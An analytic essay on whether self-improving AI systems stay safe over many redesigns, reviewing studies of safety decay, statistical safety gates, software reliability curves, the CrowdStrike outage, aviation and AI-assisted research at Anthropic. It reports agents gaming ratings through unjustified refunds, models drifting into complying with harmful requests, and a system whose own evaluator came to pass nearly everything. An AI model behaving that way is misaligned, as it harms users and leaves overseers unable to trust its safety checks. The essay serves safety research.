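In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks) as the agents improved themselves. Some retrained their underlying model, while others stored memories, built tools or rearranged the steps of their work.

For retraining, Shao and colleagues used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a language model sets itself programming problems and learns by trying to solve them. They ran it for 200 steps on two models with seven billion parameters each. Every ten steps, they measured how often the model responded safely to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The share of safe responses drifted downward throughout training, and they concluded that each step makes the model slightly less safe. Their trend lines are smoothed curves through about twenty noisy measurements. These curves are good evidence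 of a lasting decline, but weak evidence about whether it was speeding up or slowing down.

The experiment had no comparison model that received the same amount of ordinary training. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which one pass through harmless training data made two models comply with more harmful requests. Some of the loss may come from training in general, not from the model creating its own lessons, though a guardian that retrained itself would have the loss in either case.

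Shao and colleagues also found large losses in safety without any retraining. A coding agent built on a model with 480 billion parameters spent three rounds collecting strategies from its past work. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Refusals fell by an average of 15 percentage points per round, but they were measured only before and after the three rounds, so the drop in each round is unknown.

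In a longer experiment, Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds. Its safety was stable until about round 60 and then collapsed. The cause was visible in the logs. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, from which it learned that refunds bring high ratings. The agent was tested on only ten queries at a time, so a slow decline before the collapse could have gone unnoticed. An agent that acted unsafely 5% of the time would pass all ten queries in about 60% of such tests. Still, someone extrapolating from the first 50 rounds would have expected the next 50 to be safe.

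In another experiment, an automated search spent 20 rounds improving the way an agent organized its programming work. The share of harmful requests the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues traced at least part of the drop to a step that generates three solutions and picks one, which tended to favor the most detailed solution even when it was the most harmful. A single change could therefore have caused much of the drop, in which case the average drop per round would be a poor estimate of what happened in a typical round.

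Simple repairs recovered only part of the lost safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the step that picks a solution raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. A round of safety training after self-training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

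Later versions of a self-improving system don't necessarily fix the flaws of earlier ones. Pu and colleagues describe an agent that picked up an insecure programming habit from a contaminated set of test problems. Its successors inherited the habit and kept it even after more rounds of self-improvement on clean problems.

### Models trained on their own safe answers

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) describes an experiment in which the training data initially contained nothing unsafe. The experiment used self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees some extra text, such as a short comment, and the student, which doesn't see that text, learns to answer as the teacher does. After each update, the student becomes the next teacher.

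Researchers trained two models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Phi-4, on 20 harmful requests that both models initially refused or answered safely. The extra text was harmless and, on its own, didn't make the models more likely to comply. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other unsafe requests, Qwen3's compliance rose from 31% to 97% after training, and Phi-4's from 26% to 94%. Compliance also rose on a second set of 313 requests. The models did as well as before on school mathematics and on following instructions, so ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed the problem.

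The controls are strong evidence that the repetition itself caused the damage. Compliance didn't rise when Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the original model as the teacher throughout, and it fell slightly when they trained the models on the original safe answers. Adding a request for a refusal lowered compliance or left it roughly unchanged. In early trials, randomly chosen harmless requests caused no problem, but harmless requests that the researchers had specially selected did.

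A proposed explanation is that the extra text slightly shifts the first few words of an answer and that each round amplifies the shift. The models did move steadily further from their original behaviour as training went on, mostly in the opening words. If this explanation is right, a change too small to matter in one round can become serious when every round starts from the previous one's result.

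Qwen3's compliance reached 97% after six passes through the 20 requests, rising by an average of 11 points per pass. Phi-4's reached 94% after four passes, an average rise of 17 points. Neither could have kept rising at that rate for another pass, because compliance can't exceed 100%. The increases must therefore shrink eventually, but only because the models already comply with almost every request. The published figures come from the most harmful point of each run, before the models began to produce nonsense, not after a fixed number of rounds.

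The damage was greater in larger models. In tests of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the largest became 64 points more compliant, while the smallest became slightly less compliant. Smaller models tended to start more compliant, which left them less room to get worse, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that larger models respond more strongly to extra text. If the trend continued, a more capable guardian could be more vulnerable to this problem, though models with 32 billion parameters are too small to settle the question.

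Repetition doesn't always make a model less safe. In one version of the experiment, three-quarters of the requests were harmless and the model learned from answers written without the extra text. Qwen3's compliance fell from 31% to 14% in this version, while Phi-4's rose to 75%. Nobody yet has a theory that would have predicted the difference.

### Drift that levels off

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, found a different pattern. They gave an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 63 tasks in each of programming, mathematics and truthful answering. The model revised its answer to each task for up to 20 cycles, with feedback on quality and on any rules it had broken. A drift index measured how far each answer had moved from the first one in meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical pattern. The system stopped if the index passed 0.44, or for several other reasons.

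On average, the index rose during the first few cycles and levelled off by the third to fifth, after which each cycle added almost no drift. It stayed near 0.35 for programming and mathematics and between 0.38 and 0.40 for truthfulness. Results varied by task, with drift trending upward in 68 of the 189 tasks and flat or falling in the other 121.

This is the best sign in these experiments that drift can stop by itself, but it's weak. The system stops any task that passes the threshold, so the tasks that drift most drop out. Sahoo and colleagues also didn't test a system without safeguards for comparison. They expect it would have drifted more, but its answers might have settled just as quickly. They give inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that settled, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

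The index doesn't measure danger either, since correcting a mistake also moves an answer away from the first one. The number of rule violations is a more direct measure. The model committed none in programming or mathematics but 170 in the truthfulness tasks, more than half of them fabrications. They were most common in the middle cycles, so the harm in that area rose before it fell.

The model's weights never changed, and each task was a separate series of revisions. Mistakes therefore couldn't carry over from one task to the next, whereas they could in a guardian that rewrites itself.

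### Rounds that make a model safer

Safety can improve over several rounds when researchers make it the goal of each round. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an automated loop with this goal. In each round, the system attacks the current model in several ways and collects the attacks that succeed. It then tries out many combinations of training data and methods, first on a small scale and then in full. A gate accepts a new version only if it is safer, still follows instructions well and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. The accepted version with the largest safety gain becomes the starting point for the next round.

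Zheng and colleagues tested the loop on four models and measured the success rate of X-Teaming, an adaptive attack that unfolds over a whole conversation and that the loop never used for training. The average success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%, which shows that the gains extended beyond the attacks used in training. Rates for the four final models ranged from about 17% to 43%, while the lowest rate among the leading commercial and open models they tested was 56.69%. The four models largely kept their general abilities.

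Zheng and colleagues also found that the loop outperformed two established methods of safety training on nearly all of the safety tests, so the loop as a whole works well. It is less clear whether its later rounds add much. According to Pu and colleagues, the four models went through only one to three accepted rounds, and a model with one accepted round provides no evidence about whether repetition helps. A good control would put the same total effort into a single round.

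The fall from 86% to 31% seems more likely to have come from a large first cut followed by two small ones, because the loop always takes the largest gain it has found, and the easiest flaws should be fixed first. But three equal proportional cuts of about 28% each would produce the same overall result. If a guardian's hazard fell by 28% in every round forever, and the rounds were equally long, its total hazard would be finite.

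If no candidate passes the gate, the loop keeps the current model and stops, a rule that *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes for the same procedure. This prevents a failed update from affecting later rounds, but it does not reduce the current model's remaining risk. At a success rate of 31%, the chance that at least one of ten independent attacks would succeed is about 98%.

The gate compares each version's helpfulness with that of the original model, not just its predecessor, so a series of small losses can't add up to a large one. This comparison would suit a guardian well. Feng and colleagues found the same protection useful against bio-creep in medical software.

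Other experiments suggest that making a system safer in one way may make it worse in another. Pu and colleagues tested a web-browsing agent that learned from stored experience while its weights stayed the same. Experience of completing harmless tasks made the agent more likely to act unsafely. It became safer when it learned from past refusals, but it also refused more legitimate requests. A guardian that refused too readily could neglect the emergencies it exists to handle, so a falling rate of unsafe actions wouldn't by itself show that its hazard was falling.

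### Testing statistical gates

In those experiments, researchers mostly measured how a system's behaviour changed, but others have tested the gate itself. Wu and colleagues tested their budgeted gate on a small problem whose answer they knew. A program had seven settings for calculating areas under curves, and its score was the share of 36 problems it solved accurately enough. In each round, the program considered switching to another setting.

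The simulation consisted of 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. The simplest gate, called screening, compared the old and new settings on eight randomly drawn problems and accepted the new one if it did better. The other gates required a longer test after screening. One allowed a 5% chance of error on each test, while the budgeted gate spread a total 5% chance of error over all the tests it would ever run. The table shows the results for the looser of two accuracy requirements.

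| Gate | Runs with at least one non-improving change | Average final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 5% error allowed per test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 5% error budget for all tests | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The budgeted gate avoided errors but used almost nine times the resources of screening. The gate without a lifetime budget also avoided errors and used slightly fewer resources, so the longer test, rather than the budget, prevented the errors here. Under the stricter accuracy requirement, even screening made no errors, and all three gates that accepted changes reached the same final score.

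A constant risk of about 3.6% per round would explain the 76.5%, and at that rate a run would have about a one in 1,400 chance of getting through 200 rounds without an error. But a high risk in the first few rounds and none afterwards would explain the 76.5% equally well, because the share of runs with an error doesn't show when the errors happened.

In every run with an error, at least one change made the program worse. Yet screening's average final score was only about two points lower than the budgeted gate's, because the program could switch to a better setting later. If those harmful changes had been fatal, more than three-quarters of the runs would have ended early.

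The 40 rounds also provide little evidence about the long run. Forty tests can use up 97.6% of the error budget, so the experiment ended before the gate became extremely strict.

In further simulations with artificial data, the budget did reduce errors. The budgeted gate made an error in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the gate that allowed a 5% error rate per test. But almost all the errors it avoided involved accepting changes that had no effect. Each gate accepted strictly harmful changes in at most one of 2,000 runs. The budgeted gate also accepted fewer useful changes and needed more evidence, so its final scores were lower.

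Wu and colleagues also report several runs on actual machine learning, but they treat most of them as exploratory because it isn't clear that the accepted changes had passed a valid test. In the one full demonstration, the gate tested two proposed changes to an image classifier. It accepted the first, which raised accuracy on a separate set of images from about 65% to 77%. It rejected the second, which had appeared to raise accuracy by 0.4 points during development but showed no gain in the gate's test on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The gate worked as intended, but two decisions are too few to estimate its error rate.

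In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tested a less strict kind of budget on agents built with two recent language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. The agents improved their own instructions and tools while answering questions and writing programs. A greedy gate accepts any change with a higher test score, and on average 45.59% of the changes it accepted made the agent worse. With the new gate, TRUST, that share fell to 2.78%, and the largest drop in performance during a run shrank from about 5 percentage points to 0.05.

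TRUST limits the expected share of bad changes among those it accepts, not the chance of ever accepting one. Each acceptance increases its allowance for later tests, which helps it keep approving good changes. The agents it controlled ended up better than those controlled by stricter statistical gates. This tradeoff is worthwhile when mistakes can be corrected, but if 2.78% of accepted changes were fatal, a guardian would have only about a 6% chance of surviving 100 of them.

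### Classifiers and verifiers over many steps

Only one of these experiments estimated how fast a gate's risk falls with the number of steps. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens let a small neural network that steers a robot around obstacles propose 500 random changes to itself. He used three classifiers in turn as the gate. For two of them, he fitted a curve of the form 1/n^p to the false acceptance rate. Such a curve has a finite sum only if p is greater than 1.

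A classifier that never changed wrongly accepted 37% of unsafe proposals on average, and its p was 0.26, so halving the rate takes about 14 times as many steps. A gate that adapted had a lower average rate of 9%, but its p was only 0.02, so halving the rate would take about 10¹⁵ times as many steps. The third gate retrained itself every 50 steps and averaged 2%, but it became safe by rejecting every proposal after step 42, which ended all improvement.

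Scrivens tested 15 more classifiers on the same controller, and none came close to meeting both of his conditions. One classified every training example correctly and still let through many unsafe proposals. But the classifiers used their ordinary cut-offs and weren't designed to follow a shrinking risk budget. Experience alone didn't make them strict enough, but the experiment doesn't show what a gate would do if it gathered more evidence about each later proposal.

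Scrivens's ball verifier did much better. It accepted all 500 changes in one run on the robot controller, and none was unsafe. He also chained balls together in ten stages. The table shows the safety margin in three of these experiments. The units differ, so only the trend within each column is meaningful.

| Stage | Robot avoiding obstacles | Robot arm, no obstacles | Robot arm with obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
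| 1 | 0.357 | 2.88 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.186 | 3.69 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.102 | 4.31 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 5.61 | 0.001 |

Scrivens defined safety for the arm without obstacles as a minimum level of performance, so the arm automatically counted as safer when it performed better. For the arm with obstacles, avoiding them was a separate requirement, and improvement used up the margin. That arm made almost no progress after the sixth stage, because a small margin allows only small changes. A guardian in that position could keep changing forever without getting much better, and it would keep most of its standing risk.

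In one of five repetitions with the obstacles, the verifier accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. Scrivens had only estimated how sensitive the arm was to changes there, and had not proved a limit on that sensitivity.

He then applied the method to a language model with seven billion parameters during 200 steps of training. Each safety check used ten adversarial requests. The model passed all 42 checks and was still safe by that standard at the end. In a second run with 50 requests per check, it failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final model scored 98%, which didn't meet the standard. The first run's clean record was therefore largely due to its easier test.

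Even a good test is useful only if it stays the same. Pu and colleagues describe a system that revised both its skills and the method for judging them. Without fixed reference points, one of its measures came to pass almost everything. A guardian that redesigned its own safety test could similarly record a falling hazard even if its real hazard wasn't falling.

### From safety scores to fatal failures

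Safety scores don't measure the chance of fatal failure. When a model in a laboratory complies with a harmful request, usually nothing happens, and the researchers can reload an earlier version, so a compliance rate of 97% doesn't mean a hazard of 97%. Even if a model refused all 440 requests in SORRY-Bench, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it complies with fewer than about 0.7% of similar requests, and a guardian's hazard would have to be far lower than that.

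Most of the experiments were also short. Pu and colleagues list well-known studies of self-improving systems that lasted for two training cycles, 15 self-edits, 20 to 40 rounds or 100 search steps, though these units aren't comparable. They conclude that nobody has yet shown whether safety requirements survive when a system repeatedly revises its own method of improvement. Most of the models that researchers retrained were also small and much weaker than the best systems of 2026.

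Longer experiments would help by making one kind of trend more believable than another, but no experiment can prove that an endless series of risks has a finite sum. Whether the sum is finite depends on what happens after the experiment ends, so any results from the first thousand rounds are compatible with either answer.

When the risk is large, it is already practical to test whether a system's failure rate is falling fast enough. Suppose researchers ran 2,000 copies of a system for 40 rounds, as in Wu and colleagues' simulation, and recorded the round in which each copy first failed. If the hazard in round n were 0.1/n, which makes eventual failure certain, about 91 copies would first fail between rounds 21 and 40. If it were 0.1/n², which leaves a good chance of surviving forever, only about four would. If the hazard instead started at one in a million, there would probably be no failures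 under either schedule, and the researchers couldn't tell the two apart.

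## The record of systems that are repeatedly repaired

Experiments on self-improving AI have covered at most a few hundred rounds. The records of software, aircraft and species are far longer, and some show failures becoming rarer for decades. A guardian has a chance of surviving forever only if its failure rate keeps falling faster than 1/t, because a rate that falls only as 1/t still makes eventual failure certain.

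### Three curves for software failures

In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed a pattern in machines that engineers kept repairing. When he plotted failures per hour of operation against total hours, with both on logarithmic scales, the points fell near a straight line. Larry Crow, who worked for the US Army, later turned this pattern into a statistical model. The expected number of failures by time t is

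m(t) = a × t^b

and the failure rate at time t is a × b × t^(b−1). When b is between 0 and 1, the rate falls forever but the failures never stop. If b is 0.5 and a system fails ten times in its first 100 hours, it should have failed about 100 times by 10,000 hours and 1,000 times by a million. A rate that fell as fast as 1/t would need b to be zero, and then the formula gives no new failures at all. So anyone who fits a Duane curve has already assumed that the total is infinite.

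Amrit Goel and Kazuhira Okumoto made the opposite assumption in 1979. In their model

m(t) = a × (1 − e^(−ct))

so the rate falls exponentially and the expected number of failures never exceeds a. Between these two lies a model that John Musa and Okumoto published in 1984, in which each repair cuts the failure rate by the same proportion on average. Butler and Finelli's experiments on repaired programs followed roughly this trend. The rate then ends up falling as 1/t, and the number of failures grows with the logarithm of time.

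Goel and Okumoto tested their model on a program in the US Navy's Naval Tactical Data System. The program failed 26 times in its first 250 days. The table shows all three curves fitted to those 250 days and extended to day 849, the day of the last recorded failure.

| Curve | Failures by day 250 | Failures by day 849 | Failures ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duane–Crow | 26 | 72 | infinite |
| Musa–Okumoto | 26 | 48 | infinite |
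| Goel–Okumoto | 26 | 34 | 34 |
| Actual record | 26 | 34 | unknown |

The Goel–Okumoto curve predicted the later failures almost exactly, but nobody could have picked it with confidence on day 250, because the failures up to then were only about 1.5 times as probable under it as under the Musa–Okumoto curve, and about six times as probable as under the Duane–Crow curve. Its success may also have been partly luck, because the later failures came from separate periods of testing and use, and a day of testing isn't equivalent to a day of use. When Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood compared many such models on several data sets in 1986, they found that none was reliably the best.

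### Why the last faults take so long to find

A simple model of faults explains how all three curves can arise. Suppose a fault causes a failure an average of λ times a year, and engineers remove it the first time it does. The chance that the fault remains after t years is e^(−λt), so it adds λ × e^(−λt) to the failure rate. The program's failure rate is the sum of these terms over all its faults.

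If all the faults are equally easy to trigger, the sum is the Goel–Okumoto curve. If every tenfold range of rarity contains the same number of faults, with as many that appear once in 10 to 100 years as once in 100 to 1,000 years, the sum falls as 1/t. If the rarer ranges contain more faults, it falls more slowly.

Edward Adams of IBM reported in 1984 that, in several large IBM products, faults that rarely caused failures were more common than faults that often did. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A program with faults like these can fail more and more rarely for a very long time without its failure rate ever falling as fast as 1/t.

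A program that nobody changes except to repair it has a finite number of faults, so if every repair works, it can't fail more times than it has faults. Curves in which the total number of failures grows without limit better describe a system that keeps gaining new parts, such as a guardian that redesigns itself, because every new part brings faults of its own.

A guardian also can't wait for a fatal fault to cause a failure before repairing it, because nobody would be left to make the repair. Suppose a guardian has 100 faults on average, as in the Goel–Okumoto model, and each has an independent 1% chance of being fatal. It then has an average of 1 fatal fault and about a 37% chance of having none, which is also its chance of surviving forever. Repairing the other 99 or so faults doesn't change that chance unless they lead somebody to a fatal one before it causes a failure. Engineers often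 learn from near misses in this way, but the curves above contain no term for it.

### Repairs that introduce new faults

Repairs can be wrong as well. In 2011 Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes for bugs that users had run into in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect, meaning they failed to remove the bug or created another one. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the exact timing of tasks running at once, were incorrect most often, at 39%.

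Faulty repairs at that rate still leave the total number of faults finite. If a fifth of repairs each introduce one new fault, 34 original faults lead to 6.8 more, those lead to about 1.4 more, and so on, for a total of 42.5. In general, the total stays finite as long as each repair introduces fewer than one new fault on average. If that average is p, the total is the original number divided by 1 − p.

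Redesigns that add new abilities are more dangerous in the long run than repairs, because they can introduce faults even when there is no old fault to fix. If redesigns keep adding faults forever, a low rate of faulty repairs can't make up for it.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its Falcon software, which watches computers for attacks, and the computers began to crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Many of them ran critical services.

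CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault, by then about five months old, to a version of Falcon released in February. A new feature for detecting attacks was defined with 21 input fields, but the code that ran it supplied only 20 values. This did no harm as long as the 21st field held a wildcard, a setting that matches anything, because the software then didn't need to read the missing value. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard there, as did the first several updates that customers received.

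One of the July updates required a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checked new updates approved it because it was also written for 21 inputs. Falcon then tried to read a value that didn't exist. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike runs that part in the kernel, and loads it early in start-up, so that it can catch attacks that begin before ordinary programs run.

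The most worrying part for a guardian is that the clean record was such weak evidence of safety. Each successful update between February and July looked like further evidence that the feature was safe, but none of them used the broken part. The gate was built on the same mistaken assumption, so checking more updates with it would not have helped. The change that caused the crash also hardly looked like a redesign. CrowdStrike classed such updates as configuration data, not code, and sent them out far more often than new versions of the software.

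The copies failed together because they all received the update at once. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines and pausing to check for problems. Staged release would probably have caught this fault, which crashed a machine the next time the operating system sent the relevant kind of message.

CrowdStrike also corrected the number of inputs, added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of its data, and began testing every field with specific values. By 29 July, about 99% of installations of the affected type were online again. The company said the same scenario could not happen again, which is believable. But it made the repairs from outside the broken machines, using people and computers that the crash had not affected, and a civilization whose only guardian had crashed might not have such people or computers.

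### Airliners

Aviation is the best example of a dangerous technology made much safer through constant repair and redesign. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* finds that over the past two decades the fatal accident rate fell by 60% and the total accident rate by 35%. According to the magazine *Airways*, there was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

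A 60% fall over 20 years is about 4.5% a year. If that continued forever with a constant number of flights, the total number of future fatal accidents would be finite. If the number of flights grew by more than about 4.7% a year, the number of accidents per year would rise even as each flight got safer.

Those two decades of data can't show whether aviation's accident rates have fallen faster than 1/t, because the answer depends on when the clock starts. If the jet age began in 1958, it was roughly 47 years old at the start of the two decades, and a rate falling as 1/t would have dropped by only about 30% over them. The total accident rate fell by close to that, and the fatal accident rate fell twice as far. But if the clock starts 13 years before the two decades, 1/t gives a fall of 60%, about the same as the fall in the fatal rate. Someone could defend that later start by pointing to the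 arrival of modern computerized cockpits, and the data would not prove them wrong.

The rate also varies widely from year to year. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, measures fatality risk, which accounts for the share of people on board who died. IATA (2026) reports a risk of 0.17 per million flights in 2025, up from 0.06 the year before and above the five-year average of 0.12. Two crashes accounted for over 77% of the deaths on board. With about seven fatal accidents expected in a year, chance alone often moves the count by two or three, so a single bad year is weak evidence that flying has become more dangerous.

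Much of the long-term improvement came with new designs. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits the technology introduced with each generation of aircraft, along with continuous smaller improvements. The fourth and newest generation began with the A320 in 1988. In these aircraft, computers carry the pilot's commands to the wings and tail and block any that would take the aircraft outside safe limits of speed and angle. Airbus' *Accident Rates* finds that fatal accidents from loss of control in flight are 90% rarer in this generation than in the third. The comparison draws on a lot of data, since the fourth generation had made more than 257 million flights by the end of 2023.

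New designs can still begin badly. The A320 had three fatal crashes in its first four years, when few were flying. Investigators of the third thought the crew had likely confused two modes of the new autopilot. The Boeing 737 MAX, a redesign of a much older aircraft, crashed twice in 2018 and 2019, within about its first half-million flights. Both times, a false reading from one sensor caused new software, meant to keep the nose from rising too far, to push it down. Two crashes in half a million flights is more than 20 times the recent average rate. Even allowing for the small number of crashes, the MAX of those years was very probably more dangerous than the aircraft it replaced.

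New aircraft don't always follow this pattern. The Boeing 787 flew passengers for more than 13 years before its first fatal crash, the Air India disaster of 2025. Still, while the industry's redesigns have cut some risks tenfold, one raised the overall risk despite certification and extensive testing.

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, and Boeing changed the software. The world's airlines have recently had a fatal accident every seven or eight weeks on average, so the industry keeps getting failures to learn from, which a guardian would not.

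### Species

Species have a much longer record, and their failures are final. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen argued that within a group of related organisms, a species' chance of going extinct doesn't depend on how long it has existed. His explanation, which he called the Red Queen hypothesis, was that every species keeps adapting, but so do its competitors, predators and parasites, so it has to keep changing just to avoid falling behind.

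Later studies disagree about the details. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* describes a study of foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures with shells that fossilize well, which found that the extinction rate rose with a species' age, from 0.08 per million years at one million years to 0.17 at 40 million. On that curve only about one species in 260 lasts 40 million years, so the estimate for old species depends heavily on the curve's shape. Data on marine plankton suggest that the extinction rate falls slightly with age instead. Sandberg concludes that species survive roughly as if the hazard were constant, but changes in extinction rates over time and gaps in the fossil record make the data hard to trust.

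The results look better for genera, which are groups of closely related species. Finnegan, Payne and Wang reported in 2008 that older genera of marine animals were generally less likely to go extinct than younger ones. Older genera have often split into many species spread over large areas, so they may have the same advantage that a guardian gets from backup copies. This advantage doesn't require any individual species to become better at surviving.

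None of this evidence shows a hazard falling nearly as fast as 1/t over a species' lifetime. This weakens the idea that adaptation alone makes a thing last. Natural selection is a poor model of a guardian in one respect, though, because it favours whatever leaves more offspring now, with no foresight about extinction, while a guardian could aim directly at lasting. But if the guardian's enemies improve as quickly as it does, as in Van Valen's explanation, it could improve a great deal without lowering its hazard.

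### What survival can show

A recorded failure rate can fall for at least two reasons. The systems may be getting safer, or observers may be learning which ones were safe all along, as happens when a hazard is constant but of unknown size.

The same effect appears in groups. Suppose 1,000 guardians each protect a separate civilization. Half have a constant 10% chance of failing each century, and the other half a constant 1% chance. In the first century, 5.5% of them fail. After 50 centuries, only two or three of the higher-risk guardians are left, along with about 300 of the others, and the group's failure rate has dropped to about 1.1%. Judging by the totals alone, a historian would see a fivefold improvement in safety, although no individual guardian had improved.

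The rate can even rise before it falls. A reader of Sandberg's essay gives the example of a disease of old age that threatens only some members of a population. Deaths increase as the vulnerable members age, then decrease as they die out. If the historian could follow each guardian design separately, the illusion would disappear. Airbus can do something like this by comparing generations of aircraft, but nobody will have hundreds of guardians to compare.

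Software has an advantage here because one program can fail many times, and engineers can see whether a particular fault comes back. A guardian can have at most one fatal failure, and anyone studying its record while it is still running will find none. Such a record puts a limit on how large the hazard has been but gives almost no evidence of how fast it was falling.

Even with many recorded failures, the difference between a rate that falls fast enough to allow survival forever and one that doesn't may be too small to measure. Suppose observers record failures from year 1 to year 1,000 and fit a rate proportional to 1/t^p. If p is close to 1 and there are N failures, the standard error of their estimate of p is about 0.5/√N. They would need about 100 failures to separate 1.1 from 1 by two standard errors, 10,000 for 1.01, and a million for 1.001. Any p above 1 gives a finite expected number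 of failures over all time, and so some chance of surviving forever, while p = 1 gives an infinite number. However many failures are recorded, some values of p above 1 will be too close to 1 to distinguish from it.

A small constant risk can also go unnoticed while the overall risk falls. If a certain kind of accident has never happened in the 257 million flights of fourth-generation aircraft, that record shows with 95% confidence that its rate is below about one in 86 million flights. It doesn't show that the rate is zero or falling.

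A long record is therefore more useful for learning what works than for proving that a guardian will last. Flight-envelope protection and testing every input field are good ideas however the failure rate actually changes over time. Showing that the total risk is finite would require understanding why the hazard falls and why it will keep falling.

### AI that helps to build its successor

Redesigns of the leading AI systems are speeding up, partly because the systems do a growing share of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives the earlier figure as 1% in March and adds that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part of the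 work measured.

About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that month. The company screens each of their actions before it happens. In more than a billion decisions, it blocked over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. The figures don't include how many dangerous actions it let through, which matters more for safety, and a low rejection rate could mean either well-behaved agents or a weak screen.

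Outsiders can see only part of the record. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR found that models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also stresses that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

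Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that if AI systems could fully build their own successors, the risk of humans losing control might increase. The Decoder's account of that report quotes the concern that rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood". If that happened, the hazard would rise with each redesign.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the risks of AI development depend on how people proceed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he believes the right choices can make them very small, though never zero. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, a picture that resembles Jones's Russian roulette.

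Amodei proposes a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. A government agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei reports that this delay helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

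Critics have mostly asked how long the waiting period would delay AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from the same research group and estimates that superintelligence would be delayed by about four months with the 60-day wait and 37 days with the 14-day wait. The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

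The risk of each redesign depends less on the length of the delay than on what people do with it. If nobody learns anything during the 60 days, the model that starts work on day 61 is as dangerous as it would have been on day 1. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei similarly says that developers must use the extra time wisely. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If the 18,000 repairs were mostly sound, that delay may still have done more for safety than a longer wait in which nobody looked for flaws. At the error rates Yin and colleagues found in operating systems, a few thousand of those repairs would be faulty, and nobody has said how many issues remain.

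Suppose a new model has a flaw that would eventually be fatal, and testers have a 2% chance of finding it on each day of checking. The chance that they have missed it is 75% after 14 days, 30% after 60 days and 16% after 90 days. A testing period of fixed length reduces the risk of every redesign by the same factor, so the period has to grow for the risk of the nth redesign to fall in proportion to 1/n². It grows slowly, to about 230 days for the tenth redesign and 680 days for the thousandth.

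That calculation treats all flaws as equally easy to find, and Adams's data suggest that they aren't. If some are much harder to find than others, testers find the easy ones early and the chance of having missed one falls more slowly, for example as 1/(1 + w/30) after w days. A 60-day wait then leaves a third of the flaws. To make the risk fall as 1/n², the guardian would have to wait about eight years before the tenth redesign and about 820 years before the hundredth. It would build up a great deal of standing risk during those waits.

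Better methods of checking could greatly shorten those waits, and every later redesign would benefit from them. Repeating the old checks might achieve nothing. CrowdStrike's faulty code was in use for about five months before the crash. One more test, with a specific value in the last field, could have exposed the fault on the first day, whereas another five months of the same 12 tests would not have.
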